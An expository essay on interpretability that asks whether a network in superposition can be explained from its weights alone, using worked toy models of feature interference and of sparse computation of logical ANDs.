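# Can a neural network be explained from its weights alone if superposition depends on sparse inputs?

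## What a data-free explanation would be, and the argument that superposition rules it out

A neural network takes in numbers that encode an input, such as a sentence or an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of fixed numbers, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear step. The last layer produces numbers that encode the output. The fixed numbers are the network's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The intermediate numbers the network computes are its activations, which depend on the input.

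Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Most of their methods involve running the network on a large collection of texts or images, recording its activations and searching the recordings for patterns. The best-known tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rebuild each recorded activation from a small number of recurring patterns. A data-free explanation is an account of what a network does and how, obtained from its weights and architecture (the layers and how they connect), without using inputs, activations or statistics about inputs.

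Superposition casts doubt on whether a data-free explanation is possible, even though a trained network consists only of its weights and architecture. Superposition is a way of packing more information into a network's activations than they would seem to have room for. It works because of regularities in the inputs, which someone looking only at the weights does not see.

### Features that share space

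A feature is a property of the input that a network represents or computes, such as "this text is French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction. The activations of a layer with m neurons are a point in a space of m dimensions, and the network registers a feature by moving that point along the feature's own direction. When several features are present, the movements add up:

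h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present (zero if it is absent).

A space of m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than m features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap leads to interference, the error that one active feature causes in reading or computing another that shares its dimensions or neurons.

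Networks can tolerate the interference that superposition causes when features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs. Many features are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, including several of themselves. Language models have information about these people, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). Elhage and colleagues also trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five were equally important and each was active on only 5% of inputs, it kept all of them, arranged as a regular pentagon. These were small networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues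 say it is very unclear how much the results carry over to real networks.

Sparsity describes how rarely each individual feature is active, while co-occurrence statistics describe how often two or more features are active on the same input. One of the paper's everyday examples is that neurons for Harry Potter don't need to activate on scientific papers. In a general collection of text, the features "this passage is about Harry Potter" and "this passage comes from a scholarly article" each appear occasionally but almost never together. A network can therefore give them overlapping directions and make errors only on the rare passage that has both, such as one from a literary journal article about the novels. If someone then runs the same network on that journal's special issue about Harry Potter, where every page has both features, the formerly rare error occurs throughout, even though the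 weights have not changed.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example where this can be checked exactly. Three features share a plane, with directions of length one 120 degrees apart, so the overlap (inner product) of any two is −½. To read a feature, the network projects the activations onto that feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. If one feature is present at strength t, its own reading is t and the other two are −t/2, which become zero, so all three readings are correct. If all three features are present at equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activations are zero. The activations are also zero when no feature is present, so no method of reading them can distinguish the two cases.

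Suppose each of the three features is active on a tenth of all inputs. The network makes no errors if the features never occur together, but it misses all three every time if they always occur together at equal strength. The weights and the sparsity are the same in both cases.

### Three questions about one network

People who disagree about whether weights are enough are often answering different questions.

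One may want to know which mathematical function the weights compute, meaning the rule that assigns an output to every possible input, including inputs nobody will ever supply. The weights and architecture fully determine this function, and there is no serious dispute about that. In the case of the three directions, anyone who has the weights can work out without data that the input with all features active reads as empty. But a rule that one can only apply input by input does not yet explain the network.

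It is harder to say which description of the function counts as its mechanism, because one function allows many descriptions. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, imagine a network whose activations distinguish blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An analyst can describe them with four features, one for each kind of object, or with a colour feature and a shape feature. Both descriptions fit the activations. In their view, the right description is the one the later layers use, so if those layers read colour and shape separately, then colour and shape are the network's features. A commenter on the post considered the issue moot. The commenter argued that a network does not work in human concepts, and that an analyst who translates its operations with "red square" and "red circle" misrepresents nothing.

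Superposition also raises the question of whether interference is part of the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition noisily simulates a much larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron. The larger network is easier to read as a description, but it matches the real one only where the noise is small. A description that keeps all the noise is exact but may be unreadable. A 2025 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, suggests that for many purposes analysts probably want to filter out interference weights, the connections between features that exist only because features share dimensions. The note is labelled very preliminary and lists several competing definitions of what to filter. Any description that leaves something out has a domain of validity, the set of inputs on which it holds within a stated error.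 For the larger network, these are the inputs on which few of the overlapping features occur together.

The remaining questions are how often overlapping features collide on the inputs the network actually receives, and how often a collision changes the output. Both answers depend on the input distribution, the probabilities with which inputs occur. We may need to consider two distributions, because the inputs a network receives in use can differ from those in its training.

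### The argument in premises

The argument against data-free explanation has no canonical statement. Its parts come from different writers, who were mostly after something else. Put together, they run as follows:

1. A network in superposition gives accurate results only under certain co-occurrence statistics.
2. Those statistics belong to the inputs and not to the weights.
3. An explanation of a network must cover what the network does on the inputs it actually meets.
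4. Therefore the weights alone do not suffice for an explanation.

Elhage and colleagues support the claim about accuracy. They describe superposition as a trade-off between the benefit of representing more features and the harm from interference, which sparsity reduces. Shi and colleagues extend this account from storing features to computing with them. They review designs in which a layer computes the logical ANDs of many pairs of features using far fewer neurons than pairs, and the accuracy of these designs depends on a limit to how many features are active at once. The premise refers only to "certain" statistics because frequent co-occurrence is not always harmful. Features that often occur together can have directions that point roughly the same way, and Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which such features help reconstruct one another. Accuracy suffers when the inputs do not suit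 the arrangement of the directions.

That the statistics lie outside the weights is clearest from the formula for reading a feature. Suppose the network reads feature i along a direction vᵢ. In the notation used above, and with ⟨ , ⟩ for the overlap of two directions, the result is

⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩ fᵢ + the sum, over all other features j, of ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ.

The term before the plus sign is the wanted signal, and the sum is interference. Each term of the sum is the overlap ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩, which comes from the weights, multiplied by the strength fⱼ, which comes from the input. An analyst who has the weights can therefore work out how much interference any given collision would cause, but still has to learn how often it happens.

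The average error of a whole network splits along the same line. For n features that occur independently, each of them absent with probability S, Elhage and colleagues write the loss (the average error that training tries to reduce) as

L = (1−S)ⁿ Lₙ + … + (1−S) Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + Sⁿ L₀,

where Lₖ collects the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. Once the range of values that an active feature can take is fixed, the weights determine every Lₖ. The factors in front of them come from the data. As S approaches 1, the terms for inputs with one active feature or none dominate, and a network can then have a low average error in spite of doing badly whenever several features coincide. If the features do not occur independently, the single number S no longer gives the factors, and one needs the co-occurrence statistics themselves.

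Shi and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of superposition, which they take from earlier work. A set of features is in superposition, on this definition, if each of them overlaps with at least one other and if a single decoder (a procedure that reads features back from activations) recovers every one of them to within a chosen tolerance. The measure of recovery for a feature is

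R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the feature),

and both quantities in the fraction are taken over the distribution of the features. It follows that one and the same set of weights can hold a group of features in superposition for one input distribution and fail to do so for another. The looser usage of Elhage and colleagues, for whom superposition simply means more features than dimensions, does not have this consequence. Shi and colleagues conclude from a worked example that the input distribution belongs in any claim about recovery. This is a narrower thesis than the argument needs, because it concerns whether one can read features back and not what an explanation as a whole has to contain.

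The argument therefore depends on requiring an explanation to cover the inputs a network actually meets. Someone who expects an explanation to give the function, or the mechanism, can accept everything about accuracy and statistics and still reject the conclusion. People usually make this demand for the sake of safety, because they want to know whether a system will do harm where it is used. Elhage and colleagues share the motive but set a higher standard. They had found that features which occur together tend to get directions nearly at right angles, so an analyst could treat the network as having no superposition on a narrow enough range of inputs. They judged this insufficient for useful statements about safety, which they thought needed mechanistic accounts that hold both on the full distribution and off it. That standard is hard to meet with either the weights alone, which don't include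 the distribution, or a sample of inputs, which doesn't show what the network does outside that sample.

### The case for the weights, and a reader's objection

Chughtai and Bushnaq, in a post written at the research organisation Apollo Research, instead criticise the practice of decomposing activations layer by layer, in isolation from the rest of the network. They argue that it is likely to find features of the activations, which need not be features of the model.

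In one of their examples, a network receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. An analyst who studies the activations will find the curve and may think the network uses it, although no computation in the network depends on it. In another example, a layer of ten neurons approximates the square of a number. The output weights read only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, so an analyst can find that direction from the weights, but nothing in the activations marks it as special. Chughtai and Bushnaq also report that the features sparse autoencoders find depend heavily on the dataset used to train the autoencoder. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network has one definite set of features regardless of the data an analyst uses.

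Chughtai and Bushnaq propose several remedies, one of which is to use weights "instead of or to supplement activations". They write that the weights contain the model's entire functional structure, because the weights are the model. It therefore seems possible in principle to decompose the weights directly into circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. Researchers would look for the simplest way to divide up the weights, by some measure of simplicity, without decomposing the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq grant that there is a good reason to prefer activations, which is that they have far fewer dimensions than weights.

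This is a claim about what is possible in principle, made while Apollo Research was still trying to do it. It is compatible with data sometimes being needed, since the post allows weights to supplement activations as well as replace them. One commenter suggested that the post held no knockdown argument against starting from activations. The reply was that this was true, and was why the title did not say "is doomed". Another commenter agreed that understanding the weights is the ultimate goal, and was unsure whether studying activations is a useful step towards it.

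Another reader objected that however much one knows about the weights of a classifier that distinguishes A from B, one knows nothing about how safe it is until one knows what A and B are. The same weights might be safe on one problem distribution and unsafe on another, the reader argued, so a safety assessment has to characterise the distribution. This is the closest anyone in the discussion comes to demanding that an explanation cover the actual inputs, though the reader's demand applies to safety assessments in particular.

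The objection so far doesn't depend on superposition. It concerns what the inputs and outputs stand for, so it would apply equally to a network with a separate neuron for every feature. Some of that information can come without a dataset. A language model, for example, has a vocabulary, a table that matches each of its input numbers to a piece of text. Superposition adds a second dependence on the inputs, which remains after the meanings are known. The person who ran a network on the special issue about Harry Potter knew what both features meant, and the network still made errors more often than before.

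The same reader agreed that the weights of a network that performs well must contain some weak copy of its training data, but doubted that the copy would be good enough. Training preserves only what improves performance on the task, so other information about the data can be lost.

Three replies to the argument from superposition are open to someone who thinks that weights can suffice:

- The weights fix the network's output on every input, common or rare, so they determine its failures when features collide as fully as its successes when they do not.
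- An analyst can derive guarantees with stated conditions from the weights, for instance a limit on the error for every input with at most k active features, and leave it to whoever uses the network to check the condition.
- Training arranges features partly according to which of them occur together, so the weights carry traces of the very statistics that the argument places outside them.

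## Two features sharing one dimension

The smallest network in superposition has two features and one dimension, and its behaviour can be worked out by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ be the strengths of the two features. Each is 0 when its feature is absent and lies between 0 and 1 when it is present. The network combines them into a single activation:

h = x₁ − x₂

From this one number it produces two outputs, which should equal x₁ and x₂:

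y₁ = ReLU(h) and y₂ = ReLU(−h)

ReLU is a common nonlinear step that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero.

This is a special case of the toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained. Their model computes h = Wx and then ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W holds the weights and b is a list of constants called biases. Here W is [1, −1] and the biases are zero. The model uses the same weights to write a feature into h and to read it out. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post about the model, explains that if the features' directions had length one and were at right angles, reading along those directions would recover every feature exactly. With only one dimension, the two features instead point in opposite directions along a line, which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal arrangement.

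If only feature 1 is active, at strength 0.7, then h is 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0. If only feature 2 is active, at 0.4, then h is −0.4 and the outputs are 0 and 0.4. Both results are correct. Each feature interferes with the other by pushing its reading below zero, but the ReLU removes this interference. As Elhage and colleagues point out, negative interference causes no error while only one feature is active.

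Now suppose both features are active at those strengths. Then h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each output is too low by 0.4, the strength of the weaker feature. The same happens for any pair of strengths, and the summed squared error is

(y₁ − x₁)² + (y₂ − x₂)² = 2·min(x₁, x₂)².

If the two strengths are equal, h is zero and the network gives the same outputs as it would for an empty input.

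This error formula uses only the weights and the aim that outputs equal inputs. It also gives a domain of validity. For example, the error is at most 0.02 whenever the weaker feature has a strength of 0.1 or less, however strong the other is.

### How often the features meet

The average error depends on how often both features are active. Let q be the probability of that, and suppose that the strengths of active features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The smaller of two such numbers exceeds m with probability (1 − m)², so its probability density is 2(1 − m). The average of its square is

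∫₀¹ m² · 2(1 − m) dm = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6.

The average error when both features are active is twice this, or 1/3. All other inputs have no error, so the expected error is q/3.

The network could instead keep feature 1 and ignore feature 2, with W = [1, 0]. Its second output would then always be zero, and the error would be x₂². The average of x₂² is 1/3 when feature 2 is active, so the expected error is p/3, where p is the probability that feature 2 is active.

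The table compares the two options when each feature is active on half of all inputs (p = 0.5).

| How the features occur | Probability that both are active (q) | Error when they share the dimension (q/3) | Error when the network keeps only one (p/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Independently | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Always together | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The sharing network has weights 1 and −1 in every row, and each feature is equally frequent in every row. The rows differ only in how often the two features occur together, and this difference raises the error from zero to what it would be if the network left one feature out.

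Making the features rarer doesn't remove this dependence. If each is active on 5% of inputs, the error is about 0.0008 when they occur independently and 0.0167 when they always occur together, a factor of 20. The ratio of the two errors, q/p, is the probability that feature 1 is active given that feature 2 is. Sharing a dimension reduces the error a lot only if this probability is small. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* defines the sparsity of a set of features as the extent to which they tend not to be active at the same time, which is closer to q than to p. The difference between p and q is easy to miss in the basic experiments of Elhage and colleagues, because their features occur independently, so q is p².

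Even q isn't enough to determine the expected error if the features' strengths are related. If the two features always have equal strength when they occur together, h is zero on all those inputs and the expected error is 2q/3, twice as much as before. If the features also always occur together, sharing is worse than dropping one of them.

The comparison also leaves out biases. A network that omits a feature can use a bias to output that feature's average value, which gives a lower loss than outputting zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a general formula for the loss from an omitted feature with the best bias. For strengths between 0 and 1, this loss is p/3 − p²/4, or 0.104 at p = 0.5. Leaving a feature out then gives a lower loss than sharing in the bottom row of the table, but still a higher loss in the other two rows.

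Another option is to give both features the same direction, with W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. Both outputs are then the average of x₁ and x₂. This is a poor choice if the features never occur together, because each one also appears in the other's output. The expected error is p/3 − q/4, which at p = 0.5 is 0.167 for features that never occur together and 0.042 for features that always do. Whether the overlap causes or reduces errors therefore depends on the dataset. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls overlap that reduces errors constructive interference.

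Trained networks can also arrive at this solution. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the expected error of the two-feature model exactly, ignoring biases. He found that weights near [1/√2, 1/√2] are best when both features are important and frequently active, even if they occur independently. This agrees with the formulas above, where the shared direction is better than opposite directions for independent features once p exceeds 4/7.

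Importance matters as well as frequency. Suppose errors on feature 2 count I times as much as errors on feature 1. When the features have opposite directions, each contributes half of the unweighted error, so sharing gives a weighted error of (1 + I)q/6, while dropping feature 2 gives Ip/3. For independent features, sharing gives the smaller error if p is below 2I/(1 + I). A feature with a tenth of the other's importance is therefore worth storing only if p is below about 0.18. Elhage and colleagues trained two-feature networks across a range of importances and sparsities and found that the outcome switched abruptly between dropping a feature and storing both. Researchers at Redwood Research replicated the experiment and found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions.

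### Two descriptions of the same weights

There are two natural ways to put the network with weights [1, −1] into words:

- **Storage:** it stores two features in one number and reads them back.
- **Difference:** it computes x₁ − x₂ and outputs the positive and negative parts of the result.

The difference description is exact on every input, including strengths outside the range from 0 to 1, whereas the storage description is exact only when at least one of the features is absent. The two descriptions predict the same outputs on data where the features are never active together, so telling them apart requires at least one input with both features active, and a single one is enough.

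There is a good case that the difference description already explains the network. It is short, covers everything the network does, and requires no data. One can also derive the storage description from it, along with the condition under which the storage description holds. If a user later runs the network on inputs where the features are often active together, the difference description will still be right, and anyone who has it could have predicted the failures.

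The best reply is that this description only restates the network's formula, without explaining why anyone would want these two outputs. When both strengths are 1, the network outputs 0 and 0. That is correct if the task is to compute the positive and negative parts of the difference between the inputs, but badly wrong if the task is to reproduce them. We can't call the result a mistake from the description alone, because we also need to know that the outputs should match the inputs. To understand why a network with these weights does that task reasonably well, we need to know that the two features are rarely active together.

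In a different experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute absolute values, and it used the same pair of operations. For each input x, it learned one neuron for ReLU(x) and another for ReLU(−x), then added them to get the size of x. Since x is a single quantity that can be positive or negative, we wouldn't describe the two neurons as storing two features. If we saw only the step from h to the two ReLUs, we couldn't tell whether the network was recovering two stored features or computing an absolute value. The rest of the weights may settle this, since the absolute-value network then adds the two results.

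Whether the difference between two features is a natural quantity depends on what the features mean. Elhage and colleagues regard "cat" and "car" as features but "cat minus car" as a mixture of features, though they offer this as an intuition rather than a definition. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the opposite kind of example, "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". Here the difference has an obvious meaning, which is how far the pressure is from where it should be. The weights could be 1 and −1 for either pair.

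Wieciech and colleagues built sparse autoencoders whose units can take both positive and negative values, so that one unit can cover both ends of an axis. They trained them on activations from two language models and had the meanings of the two ends assessed blind. The two ends rarely had meanings that could be named as opposites. This suggests that the difference description will often be hard to state in human terms, although the autoencoder may have packed unrelated features into one unit. In interventions, however, adjusting a single signed unit worked in both directions, while using a pair of supposedly opposite ordinary units did not.

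Opposite directions can also mislead tools that rely on activations. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network on 32 features in eight dimensions and applied sparse autoencoders to its activations. For some antipodal pairs, the autoencoder learned one direction that matched both features but became active for only one of them. Someone monitoring the autoencoder would miss the other feature, even though the toy network's weights show both and pushing the activations backwards along the same direction still controlled the missed one. This is a small synthetic experiment by an independent researcher, but the cause is clear, since an ordinary autoencoder unit cannot take negative values.

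Exactness favours the difference description here, but it will not always favour a single description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests two candidate algorithms on a small network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and finds perfect implementations of both. The two-feature network is easier to settle because its descriptions disagree about some outputs.

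This network can therefore be explained without data. The difference description gives the mechanism, and adding one sentence about the task lets us calculate the error on every input. Neither step requires knowing how often the features co-occur, but we need those statistics to judge how well the network performs in use and whether "stores two features" is a fair summary of what it does there.

### Five features in two dimensions

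An exact description is harder to keep short when more features share the space. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 to fit five features into two dimensions show the progression. The five features were equally sparse but differed in importance, and errors on the more important ones counted for more.

The trained networks stored different numbers of features depending on how sparse the inputs were:

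| Inputs | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Dense (features always active) | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% sparsity | The four most important features, as two antipodal pairs |
| 90% sparsity | All five features, as a pentagon |

The two-feature formulas show why sharing a dimension becomes better than dropping a feature as inputs get sparser. If two equally important features are always active, storing them in opposite directions gives a loss of 1/3, while keeping one and replacing the other with its average gives only 1/12. At 80% sparsity, with independent features, the loss is about 0.013 for sharing and 0.057 for dropping one. At 90% sparsity, it is about 0.003 and 0.031. This calculation leaves out the differences in importance that Elhage and colleagues used, but the direction of the change is the same.

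At 80% sparsity, the network effectively consists of two copies of the two-feature network, at right angles so that the pairs don't interfere with each other. If the opposite directions have length one and the relevant biases are zero, it computes the positive and negative parts of the difference between the two features in each pair. This description is still exact and fits in one sentence, but it leaves out the fifth feature, for which the network can only output a constant.

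In the pentagon every feature overlaps with all the others. Take a regular pentagon with directions of length one, and number the features in order around it. The first output is then

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅ + b₁).

The formula is exact on all inputs, but it is no longer a familiar operation such as taking a difference. The description "stores five features" is only approximate even when a single feature is active, whereas "stores two features" was exact in that case. When only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours receive positive interference, which a ReLU does not remove. Elhage and colleagues found that networks use slightly negative biases to cut off these small unwanted readings, and longer directions to offset what the biases subtract from the wanted ones. The network then reproduces a feature that occurs alone exactly at only one strength.

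The arrangement also depends on how often each feature occurs. In a related experiment with five equally important features, Elhage and colleagues made one progressively rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out. Training did not reliably find the best arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest error. A trained network's weights may therefore reflect an unlucky training run as well as the data, which would make it harder to infer the data's statistics from them.

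Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the paper's basic results. Elhage and colleagues were least sure that the geometric arrangements would appear in real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later reported that language models show strong superposition and that their errors fall with width roughly as a toy model of this kind predicts. This supports the paper's general account of superposition, but it doesn't show that language models arrange features in pairs or pentagons.

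Guo and colleagues have since trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input. Even when the features were also equally frequent, narrow networks left many out entirely, but sufficiently wide ones represented them all. The width needed to represent them all grew roughly in proportion to the average number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. Each output of such a network still has an exact formula like the one for the pentagon, but with up to 10,000 terms. The storage description is still one sentence long, and its accuracy depends on how many features are active together.

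## Computing logical ANDs on sparse inputs

The toy networks above only store features and read them back. A network also has to compute new features from existing ones, and it can do this in superposition too. A vision model might compute "there is a car in this picture" from "there are wheels at the bottom" and "there are windows at the top". This is a logical AND, because the new feature is present exactly when both old ones are. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) uses this example and builds a general account of such computation on ANDs, because any yes-or-no function of a few features is a weighted sum of ANDs. For instance, "exactly one of a and b is present" equals a + b − 2·AND(a, b).

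The central task, Universal AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of m features with one layer of neurons. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1). With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs.

The obvious solution is to give each pair of features a and b its own neuron, which outputs ReLU(a + b − 1). The output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. This works however many features are present, and anyone can verify it from the weights, but it takes as many neurons as there are pairs. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni found a design that needs far fewer neurons but works only on sparse inputs.

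### Sharing neurons between pairs

In this design, each neuron reads a random subset of the features. Each feature gets weight 1 with some small probability r and weight 0 otherwise, and the neuron's bias is −1. The neuron therefore outputs the number of its features that are present, minus one, or zero if none are. A positive output shows that at least two of its features are present, but doesn't show which ones.

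To find AND(a, b), one averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both a and b. These neurons have a and b in common, and their other features differ at random. How far the average is from the right answer depends on which features are present:

- If a and b are both present, every neuron in the group outputs at least 1. Each further feature that is present adds 1 to the neurons that also read it, which are about a fraction r of the group.
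- If only one of them is present, a neuron outputs something only if it also reads another feature that is present. Again, each such feature affects about a fraction r of the group.
- If neither is present, a neuron has to read two other present features before it outputs anything, and only about a fraction r² of the group reads any given two.

A smaller r reduces these errors but also shrinks the groups. With n neurons, each pair's group has about r²n members, so if r is too small, some pairs have no neurons. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni set r to (log m)²/√n, which leaves about (log m)⁴ neurons for each pair. With this choice, a wider layer allows a smaller r and smaller errors.

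Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) formalized this design in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They count an AND as computed if a fixed weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, plus a constant, is within ε of the right answer on every input with at most s features present. Their main theorem shows that, if s stays fixed as the number of input features m grows, about m^(2/3) neurons are enough to compute the ANDs of all pairs of features, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even when the input features are themselves in superposition.

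The number of neurons needed depends on the version of the task. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for a single layer, but the theorems in its body give smaller numbers, about √m if the inputs are in superposition and only a power of log m if each feature has its own input. The exponent 2/3 also appears in a theorem about deep networks. All of these results describe growth for very large m. Shi and colleagues calculate that the log⁸m factor in the smallest bound is already about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, the bound also includes a factor of 1/ε² = 100, which would bring it to 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs of features.

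The toy models of Elhage and colleagues succeed if their average error is small, which depends on the input distribution. Hänni and colleagues instead require a small error on every input in a stated set, so their theorems don't need input probabilities, only a limit on how many features are present at once.

### The same weights at 3 and at 40 active features

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 40,000 neurons, about one neuron for every 12 pairs of features, and that r is 0.05. Each neuron then reads about 50 features, so it belongs to the groups of about 1,250 pairs. Each pair's group has about 100 neurons.

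Suppose s features are present, including a but not b, so the AND of a and b should be 0. Each neuron in the group for a and b receives 1 from a, which the bias cancels, leaving the number of other present features that the neuron reads. It reads each of these s − 1 features with probability 0.05, so the group's average is about (s − 1) × 0.05.

The table gives the expected average in this case and in the other two.

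| Features present in all (s) | Both a and b present | Only one present | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 1.45 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 2.90 | 1.95 | 1.13 |

If the next layer classifies an AND as true whenever the average is above 0.5, the network works well with three features present. With the same weights but more than 11 features present, the average for a typical pair with only one feature present is above 0.5, so the network wrongly classifies its AND as true. With 40 features present, the average is above 0.5 even for pairs with neither feature present, so the network classifies nearly all of the 499,500 ANDs as true, when only 780 are.

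As in the two-feature network, accuracy can differ between datasets with equal sparsity. For example, one dataset might have exactly three features present in every input, while another has 40 present in 7.5% of inputs and none in the rest. If all features appear equally often, each is present in 0.3% of inputs in both datasets, so the two are equally sparse. The network works well on the first dataset but fails on every input in the second that has any features present.

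The failure comes from the fixed threshold. Whatever s is, the average is 0.95 higher for a pair with both features present than for a pair with one. A threshold of about 2.4 would separate the two cases quite well when 40 features are present, but it would miss every true AND when only three are present. An analyst can work all of this out from the weights, but has to look at the inputs to learn which threshold suits them.

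### How much a network can compute

Sharing neurons is efficient, but it has a limit. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024, last revised in February 2026) proves a lower bound for a single architecture that must be able to compute any list of N ANDs, in any order, by changing only its parameters. The parameters then take at least on the order of N log N bits. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits and the layers are square, the network needs at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons, so a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

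The proof for networks that must always be right only involves counting. N outputs can appear in N! orders, and each order is a different task that needs its own setting of the parameters. Distinguishing N! settings takes log₂(N!) bits, or roughly N log₂N.

Adler and Shavit show that allowing a network to make some mistakes saves little, even though one setting might then work for several tasks. Suppose a network may be wrong on at most a fraction δ of the test inputs, where δ is less than one half. Two tasks solved by the same setting can then differ on at most a fraction 2δ of the inputs. But there is a very large collection of tasks that all differ from one another by more than that, so each needs its own setting. Adler and Shavit make this argument precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and find that the bound grows at the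 same rate as it does without errors. If the outputs can come in any sequence, the bound for networks that may err falls to the order of N bits.

The fraction of errors depends on which inputs are counted. Shi and colleagues explain that the proof uses only inputs that contain one of the N chosen pairs and nothing else. Over all inputs with two features present, a network that always outputs zero could be right most of the time, because few of those inputs make any of the chosen ANDs true. So even this result about weights involves a choice of inputs, although Adler and Shavit make that choice themselves rather than taking it from data.

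They also construct networks that come close to the limit, with on the order of √N·log N neurons and no errors. For inputs with up to v features present, the size of the construction grows by a factor on the order of v·2^v·log m. The v·2^v part is 24 for three features and 22,528 for eleven. Whoever designs the weights therefore has to decide in advance how many features may be present, and each extra one makes the construction much larger.

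The lower bound is compatible with the single-layer theorem of Hänni and colleagues, even though the theorem computes roughly m²/2 ANDs with about √m neurons, fewer than the bound seems to require. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family, so it doesn't constrain a network built for a single function. Hänni and colleagues need weights for only one fixed task, which is to compute the ANDs of all pairs at once.

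Adler and Shavit also give a reason to think that some assumption about sparsity is unavoidable. Earlier work by others implies that if a single layer could compute ANDs with even slight superposition on all inputs, sparse or not, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. This conjecture in complexity theory concerns how hard it is to search a collection of vectors for two at right angles. If it holds, a single layer that computes ANDs in superposition needs sparse inputs, whatever its weights.

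### Packing whole networks into one

The same idea extends from single gates to larger computations, but small errors in one layer become errors in the inputs of the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore place a correction layer after each layer of ANDs, which rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number if it is within a third of that number. A network that alternates these two kinds of layer, with about m^(2/3)·s² neurons per layer, can imitate a logical circuit of width m over many steps. The sparsity condition is stricter, because at most s features may be present at every step and not only in the input. The guarantee is also weaker, because it covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that meet this condition, and the inputs it leaves out may still be common in use.

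In Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel replaced the logic gates with small networks and asked how many of them fit into one large network. According to a note added in August 2025, some of the mathematics was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* presents a corrected design. It fits T small networks with d neurons per layer into a large network with D neurons per layer, where D is too small for each small network to have its own neurons. The design copies each small neuron onto several large neurons. Neurons from two different small networks share at most one of these large neurons, and averaging over a small neuron's copies recovers its value.

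This works if only a few of the small networks, at most k, are needed on any one input. The largest number that fits is then about

T ≈ D²/(k²d²),

apart from logarithmic factors. With D = 10,000 and d = 10, a thousand small networks would fit without any sharing. If we ignore the logarithmic factors, the formula gives 10,000 for k = 10 but only 625 for k = 40, which is worse than not sharing.

The main source of error is the inactive small networks. When a small network isn't needed, its activations are zero, but its weights remain part of the large weight matrix. Signals from the active networks leak into it through shared neurons, and in the next layer its weights carry some of the leaked signal back as noise. The noise therefore grows with the total number of small networks, T, even if k stays the same. The design also assumes that an inactive small network suppresses small disturbances,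 but doesn't specify how.

The formula is meant to keep the error small in every small network on every input. If only typical errors need to be small, about k times as many small networks fit. The number of computations we can attribute to the same matrix therefore depends on how strict the guarantee is.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected theory with hand-written weights that rotate pairs of numbers. The framework worked when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. At that value, D must be more than 250 times d for shared neurons to fit more small networks than separate neurons would. A commenter on the post noted that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition under this limit.

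### What training finds

The designs above prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on Universal AND, mostly with 100 features, 1,000 neurons and exactly three features present in each input. The networks learned the task, but with a different circuit. Most weights are zero in Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni's design, whereas every neuron in the trained networks takes input from every feature and contributes to every output.

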